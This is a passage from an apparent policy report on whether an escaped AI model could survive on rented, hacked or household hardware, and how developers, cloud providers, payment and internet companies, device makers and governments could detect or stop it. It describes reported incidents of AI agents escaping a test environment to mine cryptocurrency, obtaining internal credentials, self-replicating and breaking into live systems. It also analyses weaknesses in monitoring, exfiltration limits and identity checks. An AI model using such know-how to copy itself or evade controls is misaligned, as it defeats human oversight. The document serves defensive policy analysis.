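The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a rogue AI needs far fewer resources to survive than to compete. A hundred copies of a 27B model would cost $7,100 a day and use less than a hundred-thousandth of the chips in operation. They could be very hard to find yet still unable to compete with OpenAI. The sides disagree more about what would happen if governments slowed AI development. Legitimate users would then stop pulling ahead, and some people fear that surviving rogue agents would make the slowdown harder to maintain. Others reply that governments able to agree on a slowdown could also restrict rogue agents' access to chips. That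 seems right for large clusters, but it is doubtful that governments could restrict access to gaming PCs.

### What changed in 2026

Several premises in this debate are older than the current models, including the premise that agents lack the skill to keep themselves running. People on the "hard to eliminate" side used to guess that this would take the skill of a decent but not outstanding software engineer. After METR's and Palisade's 2026 results, it is no longer safe to assume that agents lack this skill, at least for the technical steps.

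The argument that frontier models are too large to run in many places has also weakened. Earlier estimates were based on a model that took up about 5 TB and needed eight to twelve H100 servers. One GB300 rack can hold four models of that size. A rogue AI also doesn't have to be a stolen frontier model, since the best open-weight models are only months behind.

Evidence about competition for chips has mostly supported the sceptics. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while several rough measures of demand have been growing about tenfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, almost a hundred times the rent on 16,000 H100s over the same period. In a simple Epoch AI projection, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, grow a third faster than the total and have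 about 80% within five years. That would leave much less for anyone else to rent, though shortages come and go, as the oversupply reported in November suggests.

The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI took days to notice it. This seems to weaken the assumption that large operations get noticed quickly. A cloud provider with thousands of customers would have less reason to look for such an operation than OpenAI did.

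Researchers supplied the machines in the replication tests at Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic, so no copy had to earn money to rent hardware. Until somebody tests whether a copy can do that, estimated doubling times on rented hardware will depend on guesses about how much it could earn.

### The four kinds of host compared

The speeds below are for a single stream of text, and some are theoretical maximums.

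| Host | Largest model it could hold | Speed | Main limit | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Any current model, including the largest proprietary ones | Up to about 250 tokens a second for a 4-bit 27B model on one H100 | Money, and the risk that the provider or developer notices | Strong that the hardware is suitable; weak that a model could rent and keep it without help |
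| Hacked servers | 122B in tests; larger only on GPU clusters | As in data centres with a GPU; up to about 22 tokens a second for a 4-bit 27B model without one | Few vulnerable servers have enough memory or a suitable GPU | Moderate: agents made working copies, but on undefended test machines |
| Household devices | About 40B on the best gaming PCs; 26B across 15 TV boxes | Tens of tokens a second or more on a gaming PC; 0.39 on the TV boxes | Memory and speed | Strong that models can run; weak that small ones can spread by themselves |
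| Satellites | 27B on one H100 in orbit; several terabytes if SpaceX builds Starmind as planned | Similar to the same chip on the ground | Very few suitable satellites, all under an operator's control | Weak: a small model has run in orbit, but nobody has published a replication test there |

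## What can developers, cloud providers and device makers do?

Private companies run most of the services an escaped model would depend on, so they could cut it off without waiting for a new law. Their defences are strongest against a large proprietary model, which is slow to transfer and needs expensive hardware. These defences are much less effective against a small open-weight model, because anyone can download one and a rogue copy looks much like one run by an ordinary customer.

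### Guarding the weights

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main ones. An employee who needs access to the model's weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved programs, and decoy systems help expose intruders.

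Requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights should hinder both human thieves and rogue AIs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for some of OpenAI's internal services. Under a rule like Anthropic's, one employee's stolen credentials wouldn't be enough to reach the weights, provided the approval system was secure.

Anthropic planned these controls around human attackers. Its list covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not governments that target Anthropic specifically or insiders who already have access to the systems that process the weights. A misbehaving model is probably most like those insiders, since it runs on the same systems. Anthropic also said it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, which makes sense against a human attacker but is a weaker check if Claude itself is misbehaving.

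### Limiting how much data can leave

One of the new controls is Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit takes a long time and looks unusual, so security systems can block the transfer before it finishes.

Palisade's replication study cited a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The last column below gives the speed limit that would make a theft take that long.

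| Size of model | Weights | Time to leave at 10 Mbit/s | Limit for a ten-day transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 3 hours | 0.125 Mbit/s |
| 122B at 8 bits | 122 GB | 27 hours | 1.1 Mbit/s |
| Kimi K3 (about 4 bits) | 1.56 TB | 14 days | 14 Mbit/s |
| GPT-5.5 at 4 bits, if it has 9.7T parameters | 4.9 TB | 45 days | 45 Mbit/s |

The servers still have to send answers to customers, but text is tiny compared with weights. An H100 that produces 2,500 tokens per second in total for twenty users sends out about 10 kilobytes of text per second, or 0.08 megabits. A limit of 45 megabits per second would allow the text from more than 500 such chips. The limit needed for a 27B model would allow the text from fewer than two chips, so a developer couldn't protect a small model this way and still run a business on it.

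Even for a large model, a single company-wide limit on outgoing data wouldn't work. A developer with a million chips sends out far more than 45 megabits of text per second, so it has to set limits for smaller groups of machines and check that what leaves them really is text for customers. It also has to move weights to new data centres from time to time, which requires an exception to the limit that must itself be guarded.

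Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and published no figures for them, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft of Claude would take. It expected to tighten the limits over time until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. It said that setting the limits had already helped by forcing it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

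Anthropic wrote that it may eventually have to keep model weights on networks with no outside connection. That would make it hard to offer the model over the internet, unless a narrow, closely monitored channel carried text between users and the model.

### How secure are the developers?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 11 companies whose policies include protecting model weights. It is harder to tell how well they do it. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for AI developers, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not governments with greater resources.

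The same article describes a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. This let them use the model but didn't give them its weights, so Anthropic could still end their access.

Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests, and in August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called the incidents partly a failure of operational security. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes among the changes that followed. These would help catch an agent before it reached the weights. They matter more here than most of the 2025 controls because they deal with the model's own behaviour.

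Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of security than it had at the time, eighteen months after it introduced the new controls.

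Protection against the most capable governments is further off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead. A developer that waits until its model needs this level of security will be too late to build the data centre for it.

Developers also keep weights in data centres that belong to other companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies has to cover any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including penetration tests and approval for access. That is a reasonable answer in principle, but Anthropic has less control over a partner's staff and buildings than over its own.

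None of this affects open-weight models.

### Sites that distribute open weights

Most people who want an open-weight model download it from a public site such as Hugging Face. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could download its weights again from such a site instead of carrying them, and Palisade's agents sometimes did.

A hosting site can scan uploads for malware, remove a model, or require people to log in before downloading one. Hugging Face lets developers ask users for contact details and approve each request for access. Developers who want as many users as possible have little reason to turn this on, and it doesn't affect copies that people already have.

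A site could also look for odd patterns in its downloads. A botnet as large as Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of a 26B model. Popular small models get millions of downloads a month, so an extra 133,000 could go unnoticed in the total. Thousands of near-identical requests from home internet connections would be easier to spot.

Removing online copies is most useful against a leaked proprietary model, because no site should be offering it and its developer can identify it and ask for it to be taken down. But removal has to be very fast. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. LLaMA's largest version took up about 130 GB. A model of several terabytes would spread more slowly, because far fewer people have room to store it or a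 reason to try.

### Cloud providers

A cloud provider can stop a copy of the model at three points: when the customer opens an account, when the customer asks for more GPUs, and while the model is running. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that the provider can cut off rented computing at any stage and already measures each customer's usage for billing. A chip maker has no such control once it has sold the chip.

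Identity checks are the main defence at sign-up. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that American providers adopt the checks that banks use. These could be a serious obstacle for a model acting alone, since every model failed the simulated identity check in RepliBench in 2025. They would be less effective against a model with a human partner, because the partner can show a real passport.

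Providers may also not know who ultimately uses their chips. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. This came to light only when Reuters journalists examined Chinese procurement records. If a university can use a large provider's restricted chips without anyone raising the alarm, an AI with a plausible company name might too.

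Cloud providers can limit a customer's spending without knowing who the customer is. At November's prices, a limit of $500 a day for new customers would rule out the eight B300s that Kimi K3 needs, which cost $2,080 a day. It would still allow seven H100s, enough to run seven copies of a 27B model. A lower limit would also turn away students and small companies, and customers who pay on time will eventually expect their limit to rise.

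### Spotting a rogue workload

Once an escaped model is running in the cloud, the provider has to distinguish it from the models other customers run. Providers already face a similar problem with cryptocurrency mining. Amazon, for example, sells a service called GuardDuty that flags a customer's server when it contacts addresses associated with cryptocurrency. This works because mining software usually has to report to a known network, whereas a language model doing inference doesn't have to contact any particular address.

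Monitoring can catch a rogue AI without recognising it as one, by flagging traffic that breaks the rules. It has already caught at least one agent using computers for its own purposes. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. They found out when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, which they first took for an ordinary security problem.

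An agent that breaks no rules would be much harder to find, and searching for one would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers and a rogue AI controls ten of the accounts. A detector that catches 90% of rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would produce nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Staff would have to investigate more than a hundred customers for each rogue account they found. Suspending every flagged customer before investigating would shut down many legitimate businesses.

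More accurate detection would require providers to look more closely at what customers do. A provider can see how much power a server draws and how much data it sends without reading the data. To find out which model is running, it might have to inspect the customer's files or memory. Hospitals and banks would object, and some pay extra for chips that encrypt memory so that the provider can't read it. Developers of proprietary models want the same protection for their weights when they rent servers, but encryption that keeps Claude's weights safe from a cloud company's staff would also hide a stolen copy from them.

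Without that kind of inspection, complaints from the victims of an attack are probably the provider's most useful sign.

### Uneven standards

Smaller GPU clouds often ask new customers fewer questions than the biggest ones do. Saturn Cloud, which sells software for working on rented GPUs, writes that new customers can typically sign up, add a payment method and start using GPUs within minutes. Customers like the quick sign-up, and it is one of the few advantages a small provider has over Amazon.

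SemiAnalysis, which tests these cloud providers, thinks most of them are bad at security. It offers a free program that lets customers check whether a rented machine has outdated software with known flaws. The program covers only what a customer can see, and SemiAnalysis also interviews providers and their clients. A provider that hasn't updated its machines is unlikely to be good at noticing a rogue customer, and an agent might get in without an account.

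One provider's strict checks are less effective if a rejected applicant can go to another provider. Suppose each provider independently turns away 95% of fake applicants. Someone who applies to 20 such providers still has a 64% chance of getting in somewhere, since 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, and a few careless providers would raise that chance. Providers could share details of the applicants they reject, as banks do with suspected fraudsters, but then every other provider might also turn away an honest customer whom one had rejected by mistake.

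Cloud providers' measures don't cover machines that a model has hacked or bought, or computers in people's homes. On a decentralised marketplace, each machine's owner would have to carry out the checks, or the marketplace would have to require them.

### Payment companies

An escaped model that rents hardware has to pay for it, so payment companies could stop it even if the cloud provider doesn't check who its customers are. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* notes that banks verify their customers' identities, cryptocurrency exchanges screen wallets, and payment processors check who ultimately owns a business. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it benefits if they become more common, but these practices are well established.

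Payment companies can refuse to open an account, decline a card or hold a suspicious transfer without knowing anything about AI. The issuers of some dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze tokens at a particular address, but nobody can freeze bitcoin this way. A model could still receive bitcoin directly from a client and pay a provider that accepts it. The models tested in RepliBench could already send cryptocurrency in 2025, so the obstacle is finding clients and a provider willing to use bitcoin.

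Fraud detection is less likely to help once an account is open. A payment of $71 a day to a cloud company looks ordinary, because small software firms pay that much to rent one GPU. The bank sees the amount and the recipient but not which program is running. Running a stolen frontier model would cost over $6,000 a day, and payments that large would get more attention, particularly from a new account with no obvious source of income.

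Stricter checks also shut out legitimate customers. Many people have no passport or credit history, and automated systems already block many honest payments. Payment companies cannot stop a model that runs on stolen computing power, because it makes no payments.

### Internet providers

Internet providers can see how much data each customer sends and where it goes, even when encryption hides the contents. This is most useful for detecting a model that is spreading between homes, because TV boxes rarely upload several gigabytes. Downloads are less revealing. A 26B model takes up 14 GB, less than many video games, so a box downloading one from Hugging Face would look like somebody installing a game. Hugging Face would have a better chance of noticing than the internet provider.

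Size is also no help to providers if the weights stay elsewhere and the device runs only a harness. Providers must then rely on lists of addresses that criminals are known to use, many of which they already block to protect customers from ordinary malware. Somebody has to identify an address before it can be listed, so blocking works better against an established network than a new one.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic suggested providers could quarantine infected customers by restricting their connection until they fix the problem. There is some evidence that this works. In a study published in 2019, Çetin and colleagues tested quarantine with a Dutch provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, a botnet that spread through routers and cameras. Quarantine cleared 92% of the infections within two weeks, while notifying customers only by email made no measurable difference.

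The benefit was smaller than 92%, since more than half of the infections among customers who were told nothing also disappeared. Restarting a device removes Mirai, and people restart their devices anyway. Malware installed on a TV box at the factory would survive a restart, and the customer would probably have to throw the box away.

Quarantine is also a harsh response to a false alarm. It can cut off a whole household, including phones, work computers and any medical devices that use the connection. An internet provider can't see a transfer between two devices in the same home, so at best it would notice an infected household when the model attempted a transfer out of the home.

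### Device makers

The worm in Zhou and Freeman's test attacked targets that required no login. A device that comes with its own password and no open remote-control connection would have blocked that route. These defaults cost little and work even if the owner knows nothing about security. Automatic updates let the maker fix flaws it discovers after the sale.

Updates matter more as AI gets better at finding flaws, but a patch only helps if the device can receive it. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to "verifying, disclosing, and patching" them, TechInformed reports. Companies working with Claude Mythos Preview also use it to write the patches. A company that runs a website can install a patch the same day. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) contrasts this with household appliances and industrial equipment, whose flaws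 can be easy to find but hard or impossible to patch.

More secure devices would take years to replace the ones already in homes. If every new TV box were secure from today and people replaced a fifth of their remaining old ones each year, about half of the old boxes would still be in use after three years. Many would still be in use after their makers had gone out of business.

For some boxes, the maker or its suppliers are the source of the problem. The devices in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet, for example, came with malware already installed. Google can keep its own apps off an uncertified box but can't repair it, because anyone may use the basic Android code without Google's permission. Online shops can do more by no longer selling the brand, though they would have to do so repeatedly because a seller can relist the same box under another name.

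The home computers best able to run a model usually get regular updates while their operating system is supported. Security software could warn the owner when an unfamiliar program fills the graphics card's memory. But many owners of gaming PCs run AI models on purpose, and they will soon turn off a warning that appears every time they do.

Makers of cheap devices have the weakest reason to provide updates, because they earn nothing from a device after selling it. If updates cost even $1 per device per year, five years of updates would use 9% of a $55 price, which may well be more than the maker's profit. An update system also needs protection, because anyone who took it over could install software on every device that accepts its updates.

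## Which parts of the hardware supply can governments control?

Governments have the most control over AI chips before a customer owns them. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and machinery. After the first sale, the chips spread among thousands of owners in many countries, and an escaped model needs at most a few dozen chips. Most laws in force or under discussion in December 2026 target foreign states and companies and would affect a rogue AI only indirectly.

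### Few factories, few suppliers

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. It prints their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all of the fast memory that data-centre GPUs use to hold a model's weights.

Barnett calls this concentration an asset that governments should preserve, because they would have only a few facilities to monitor. He thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. A cheaper way of making chips without enormous factories would undo the advantage, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

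Control over chip production would affect a rogue AI indirectly, since the AI wouldn't order chips from TSMC itself. Governments can influence who receives new chips and can require makers to build in features such as a location check. If the world's stock of AI computing keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold after such a requirement takes effect would make up about 62% of that stock after one year and 85% after two. Older chips without the required features would still exist, and twenty H100s are enough to hold the weights of Kimi K3.

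The supply chain could also become less concentrated. China already makes some AI chips, and Barnett recommends export controls on chip-making equipment to keep more countries from doing the same. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would tighten those controls. It would restrict sales of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give partner countries 150 days to align their own rules, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Such controls slow China down but also give it a stronger reason to develop its own chip-making equipment.

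### Barnett's plan covers training

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. *The Closing Window* asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. In the plan it describes, governments would:

- ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing
- gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres
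- use monitoring on the hardware to check that nobody is doing banned training or tampering with the chips
- track chip production so that only those data centres receive new chips
- restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as ways of training one model across many small sites
- let other countries verify all of this

The plan relies on training being huge and visible, but running a finished model is neither. Rules for clusters of 1,000 chips or more would cover every training run on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs but miss a server with eight B300s, which can run Kimi K3.

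Barnett accepts this limit. His plan lets people keep using today's models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. If somebody trained a model that was catastrophically dangerous, governments would also have to monitor inference and supervise even small clusters that could run it. He thinks this may be prohibitively difficult, partly because nobody could verify that every copy was gone. He also thinks that not training the model would cost far less. That is a good argument for acting early, but it helps little once people have downloaded a capable open-weight model.

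### What monitoring inference would demand

One idea in Barnett's paper is that governments might limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster can have, to prevent training across many small sites. This could be adapted for inference. For a rogue AI, limiting memory makes more sense than limiting the number of chips, since memory usually determines which machines can hold the model. The limit would have to be just below the size of the model's weights.

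| Model to exclude | Memory limit | Machines that would need monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (about 4 bits) | 1.5 TB | Servers with eight B300s, and larger clusters |
| 122B at 8 bits | 120 GB | Any server with two or more 80 GB GPUs |
| 27B at 4 bits | 13 GB | Gaming PCs with 16 GB cards or better, and many ordinary PCs if their main memory counts |

The first limit would affect companies and universities that can afford a very expensive server. The last limit would put a large share of the world's home computers under government supervision, which no democracy is likely to accept.

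Monitors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Barnett describes two options, detecting banned kinds of work or verifying that chips run only approved models. A chip could verify a model by computing a short digital fingerprint of its weights and comparing it with a list of approved ones. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and people routinely adapt open-weight models, so every adapted version would need its own approval.

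Barnett says that if governments didn't trust the monitoring, they could demand full visibility into what every chip was running. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm they were off. That would stop both a rogue copy and all legitimate work on those machines.

### The American rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced American chip could rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, decided that the controls didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud.

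A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that exception. It is meant to stop companies based in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Anyone who exports or transfers such chips needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply those companies with a significant amount of computing. Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Chips for American companies in those five countries are exempt if the companies' suppliers report the shipments.

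The rule is binding now, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could revise it. Data centres that were already serving the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings.

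Those 760 chips could hold 38 copies of Kimi K3's weights and would cost about $54,000 a day to rent, so an escaped model would stay well below the threshold for a long time. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and a rogue AI has none. The rule might still help indirectly, because data centres must now investigate who owns and controls their customers, and that could expose a company with no real people behind it.

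The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that this also removed the export-control category for AI model weights. A licence requirement for weights wouldn't have physically stopped a model from copying itself, but it would have given developers another legal reason to guard the weights.

### Checks on cloud customers

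In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The purpose was to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Of all the American proposals, this one would probably affect a rogue AI most directly, because it applied to customers however few chips they rented. But it covered only foreign customers, so its value would depend on how carefully providers checked who was foreign. It also didn't apply to foreign cloud companies that had no American parent and resold no American service.

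A narrower duty already applies to some exports to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an exporter must describe how the recipient checks its customers to prevent military users from getting remote access, and must list intended remote users in certain countries. A rogue AI trying to rent one of these chips might have to get past those checks, but they don't apply to the far larger number of chips in American data centres.

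Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend export law to remote use of controlled chips, so it too is mainly about foreign companies. The annual defence bill now includes similar restrictions on Chinese companies.

### Bills to check where chips are

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling by requiring a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips after they leave the United States. In early December 2026 it was still a bill, but close to becoming law. Faisal reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker needed to approve adding it to the annual defence bill. The same package includes the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18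 months.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply with a chip-tracking requirement: inspecting the buildings, having companies attest to where their chips are, or having the chips respond to a signal from a server. The third works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Comparing response times from several servers in known places narrows the area further.

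In public, chip makers disagree with lawmakers about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them. The claim of infeasibility became harder to believe on November 30, when Nvidia announced that GPU cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

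*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends signal-based checks backed by physical inspections. It concludes that these would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but not trivial price. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, so that chips don't disappear from the records when they change hands.

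*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill allows "periodic" inspections, and Rehman points out that an owner who expects a visit can move the chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about surprise visits is sound.

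A location check would do little about a rogue AI running on rented or hacked chips, because those chips would be where their owner said they were. It would be more useful if a model or its human partner bought chips through smugglers. The bill also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most AI computing power is.

### Device-security laws in Britain and the EU

Laws on household devices aim to make them harder to hack, whoever the attacker is. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied since April 2024 to phones, smart TVs, routers, cameras and other connected products that people buy for their homes. Manufacturers may not give every unit the same default password or one that is easy to guess. They must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say how long they will provide updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide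 revenue, whichever is higher.

The law doesn't set a minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by openly promising very little. It also excludes most desktop and laptop computers, which are the household machines best able to run a capable model.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader, covering almost all hardware and software that can connect to other devices or a network, including PCs. Makers will have to sell products with secure default settings and fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but most other duties start in December 2027. Earlier EU security requirements for wireless devices have applied since August 2025.

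These laws would hinder a rogue AI as they would any other intruder. A product that accepted connections without a login, as the targets in Anthropic's replication test did, would have trouble meeting the EU requirements. But the new duties mostly apply to products sold after they take effect, and some of the cheapest TV boxes come from sellers abroad who ignore the existing rules. Both laws also put duties on importers and shops, so regulators can fine a local business when the seller is abroad.

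### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes controlling AI chips much as governments control enriched uranium. This part of the plan, called "compute security", is aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small hostile states, but some of its measures would also work against a rogue AI.

The plan starts with records. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and owners with a good track record could skip further licences if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the list, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Inspectors would also confirm the destruction of chips declared broken or obsolete, to prevent their resale. A complete list of owners would save time after an escape, because investigators would know whom to call.

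They would then add security features to the chips through firmware, the built-in software closest to the hardware. Existing chips such as the H100 already have some of the necessary functions. A chip could estimate its location and shut down if it was in the wrong country, or connect only to chips on an approved list. It could also need regular permission from a trusted authority to keep working.

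Limiting how many chips can be connected would hinder a large model more than a small one. If H100s could work only in groups of eight, no group could hold Kimi K3, but each chip could still run a 27B model. Eight B300s can hold Kimi K3, so officials would need to lower the limit as chips gained memory.

Requiring chips to get regular permission to run is the only measure here that could stop a copy on a chip whose owner was unable or unwilling to switch it off. A refusal would take effect only when the chip's permission came up for renewal, so with weekly renewals a copy could keep running for up to seven days after the authority decided to refuse. At the 54 minutes per copy that Palisade measured, the model could set up nearly 190 more copies in that time if it found suitable servers. The authority would also have to know which chip the copy was on.

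A remote switch is also dangerous, because anyone who took it over could shut down chips that hospitals and banks rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues want these features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, though they don't expect perfect security. They expect better versions to spread as owners replace old hardware.

### Smuggling and states that refuse

Some chips already escape the controls. CSET calls it indisputable that buyers are diverting chips to China and other unauthorised countries, though nobody knows how many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. Barnett worries that smuggled chips leave no formal records, so the usual ways of tracking money and shipments miss them.

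Better enforcement could make smuggling rarer and more expensive, which may be enough to slow a rival country. But an escaped model needs so few chips that a small amount of smuggling matters more. If, for illustration, 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025 were missing from official records, those 160,000 chips could hold 8,000 copies of Kimi K3. However, most smuggled chips belong to people who paid a lot for them and want to use them, so these owners have their own reasons to remove an escaped model.

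Some states might refuse to take part, or hide chips in military data centres. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure could deal with a few such states if they had little hardware, but enough untracked chips could make the system unworkable. China objects even to the current bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its reaction in July to the plan to put them in the defence bill.

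Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other. Satellite images, power use and sales records could also reveal a good deal without anyone entering a building. Hendrycks and colleagues add that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure its nuclear material because neither side gained from losing track of it.

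The comparison applies better to rogue AI than to competition between states. A government that refused to let foreigners count its chips might still want to rid its own data centres of an AI that nobody controlled. It might be less keen if the escaped model was American and its own companies wanted to use it.

### Privacy, cost and falling hardware needs

A chip that reports its location or needs permission to run gives somebody power over its owner. In 2025, after Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, the company published a statement opposing kill switches in its chips and warning that hackers could exploit them. Location checks are much less intrusive, because knowing that a chip is in Germany reveals nothing about what its owner is doing with it. CSET suggests that an independent organisation should run the system to avoid conflicts of interest. Protecting privacy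 is much harder if officials also want to know which model a chip is running.

Some of the burden would fall on ordinary users. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent from large data centres instead. This would leave fewer places where a model could run undetected, and most start-ups already rent. But a hospital that keeps patient records on its own server for privacy would have to send them elsewhere, and everyone would depend more on a few cloud companies. Barnett says his recommendations would impose relatively small burdens today. That seems fair for tracking large clusters, but less so for restricting sales.

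All these controls weaken over time as training AI models takes less hardware. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 GPUs to train today would need about 100 in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in less than two years at the faster rate. Barnett writes that controlling AI through its hardware would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

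He proposes restricting the research that causes the decline, and starting to track chips before the decline goes much further. He admits that research bans would be hard to enforce and verify, particularly once AI systems can do the research themselves. For inference, the decline is already well advanced, since a gaming card can run a capable model. Controls on data-centre chips could still keep the largest models off most unmonitored machines, but controls on a 27B model would have to cover computers in people's homes.

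## Could a model that had already spread be shut down?

Companies and governments could probably shut down most of the running copies of a model that had spread, but nobody could prove that the last one was gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an off switch works well when people notice the danger in time, know which machines to switch off, can reach them, and can stop them without causing something worse. If copies were running on hundreds of strangers' machines, finding and reaching them all would be hard, and the most drastic measures proposed for stopping them could easily cause something worse.

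### What happened after botnet takedowns

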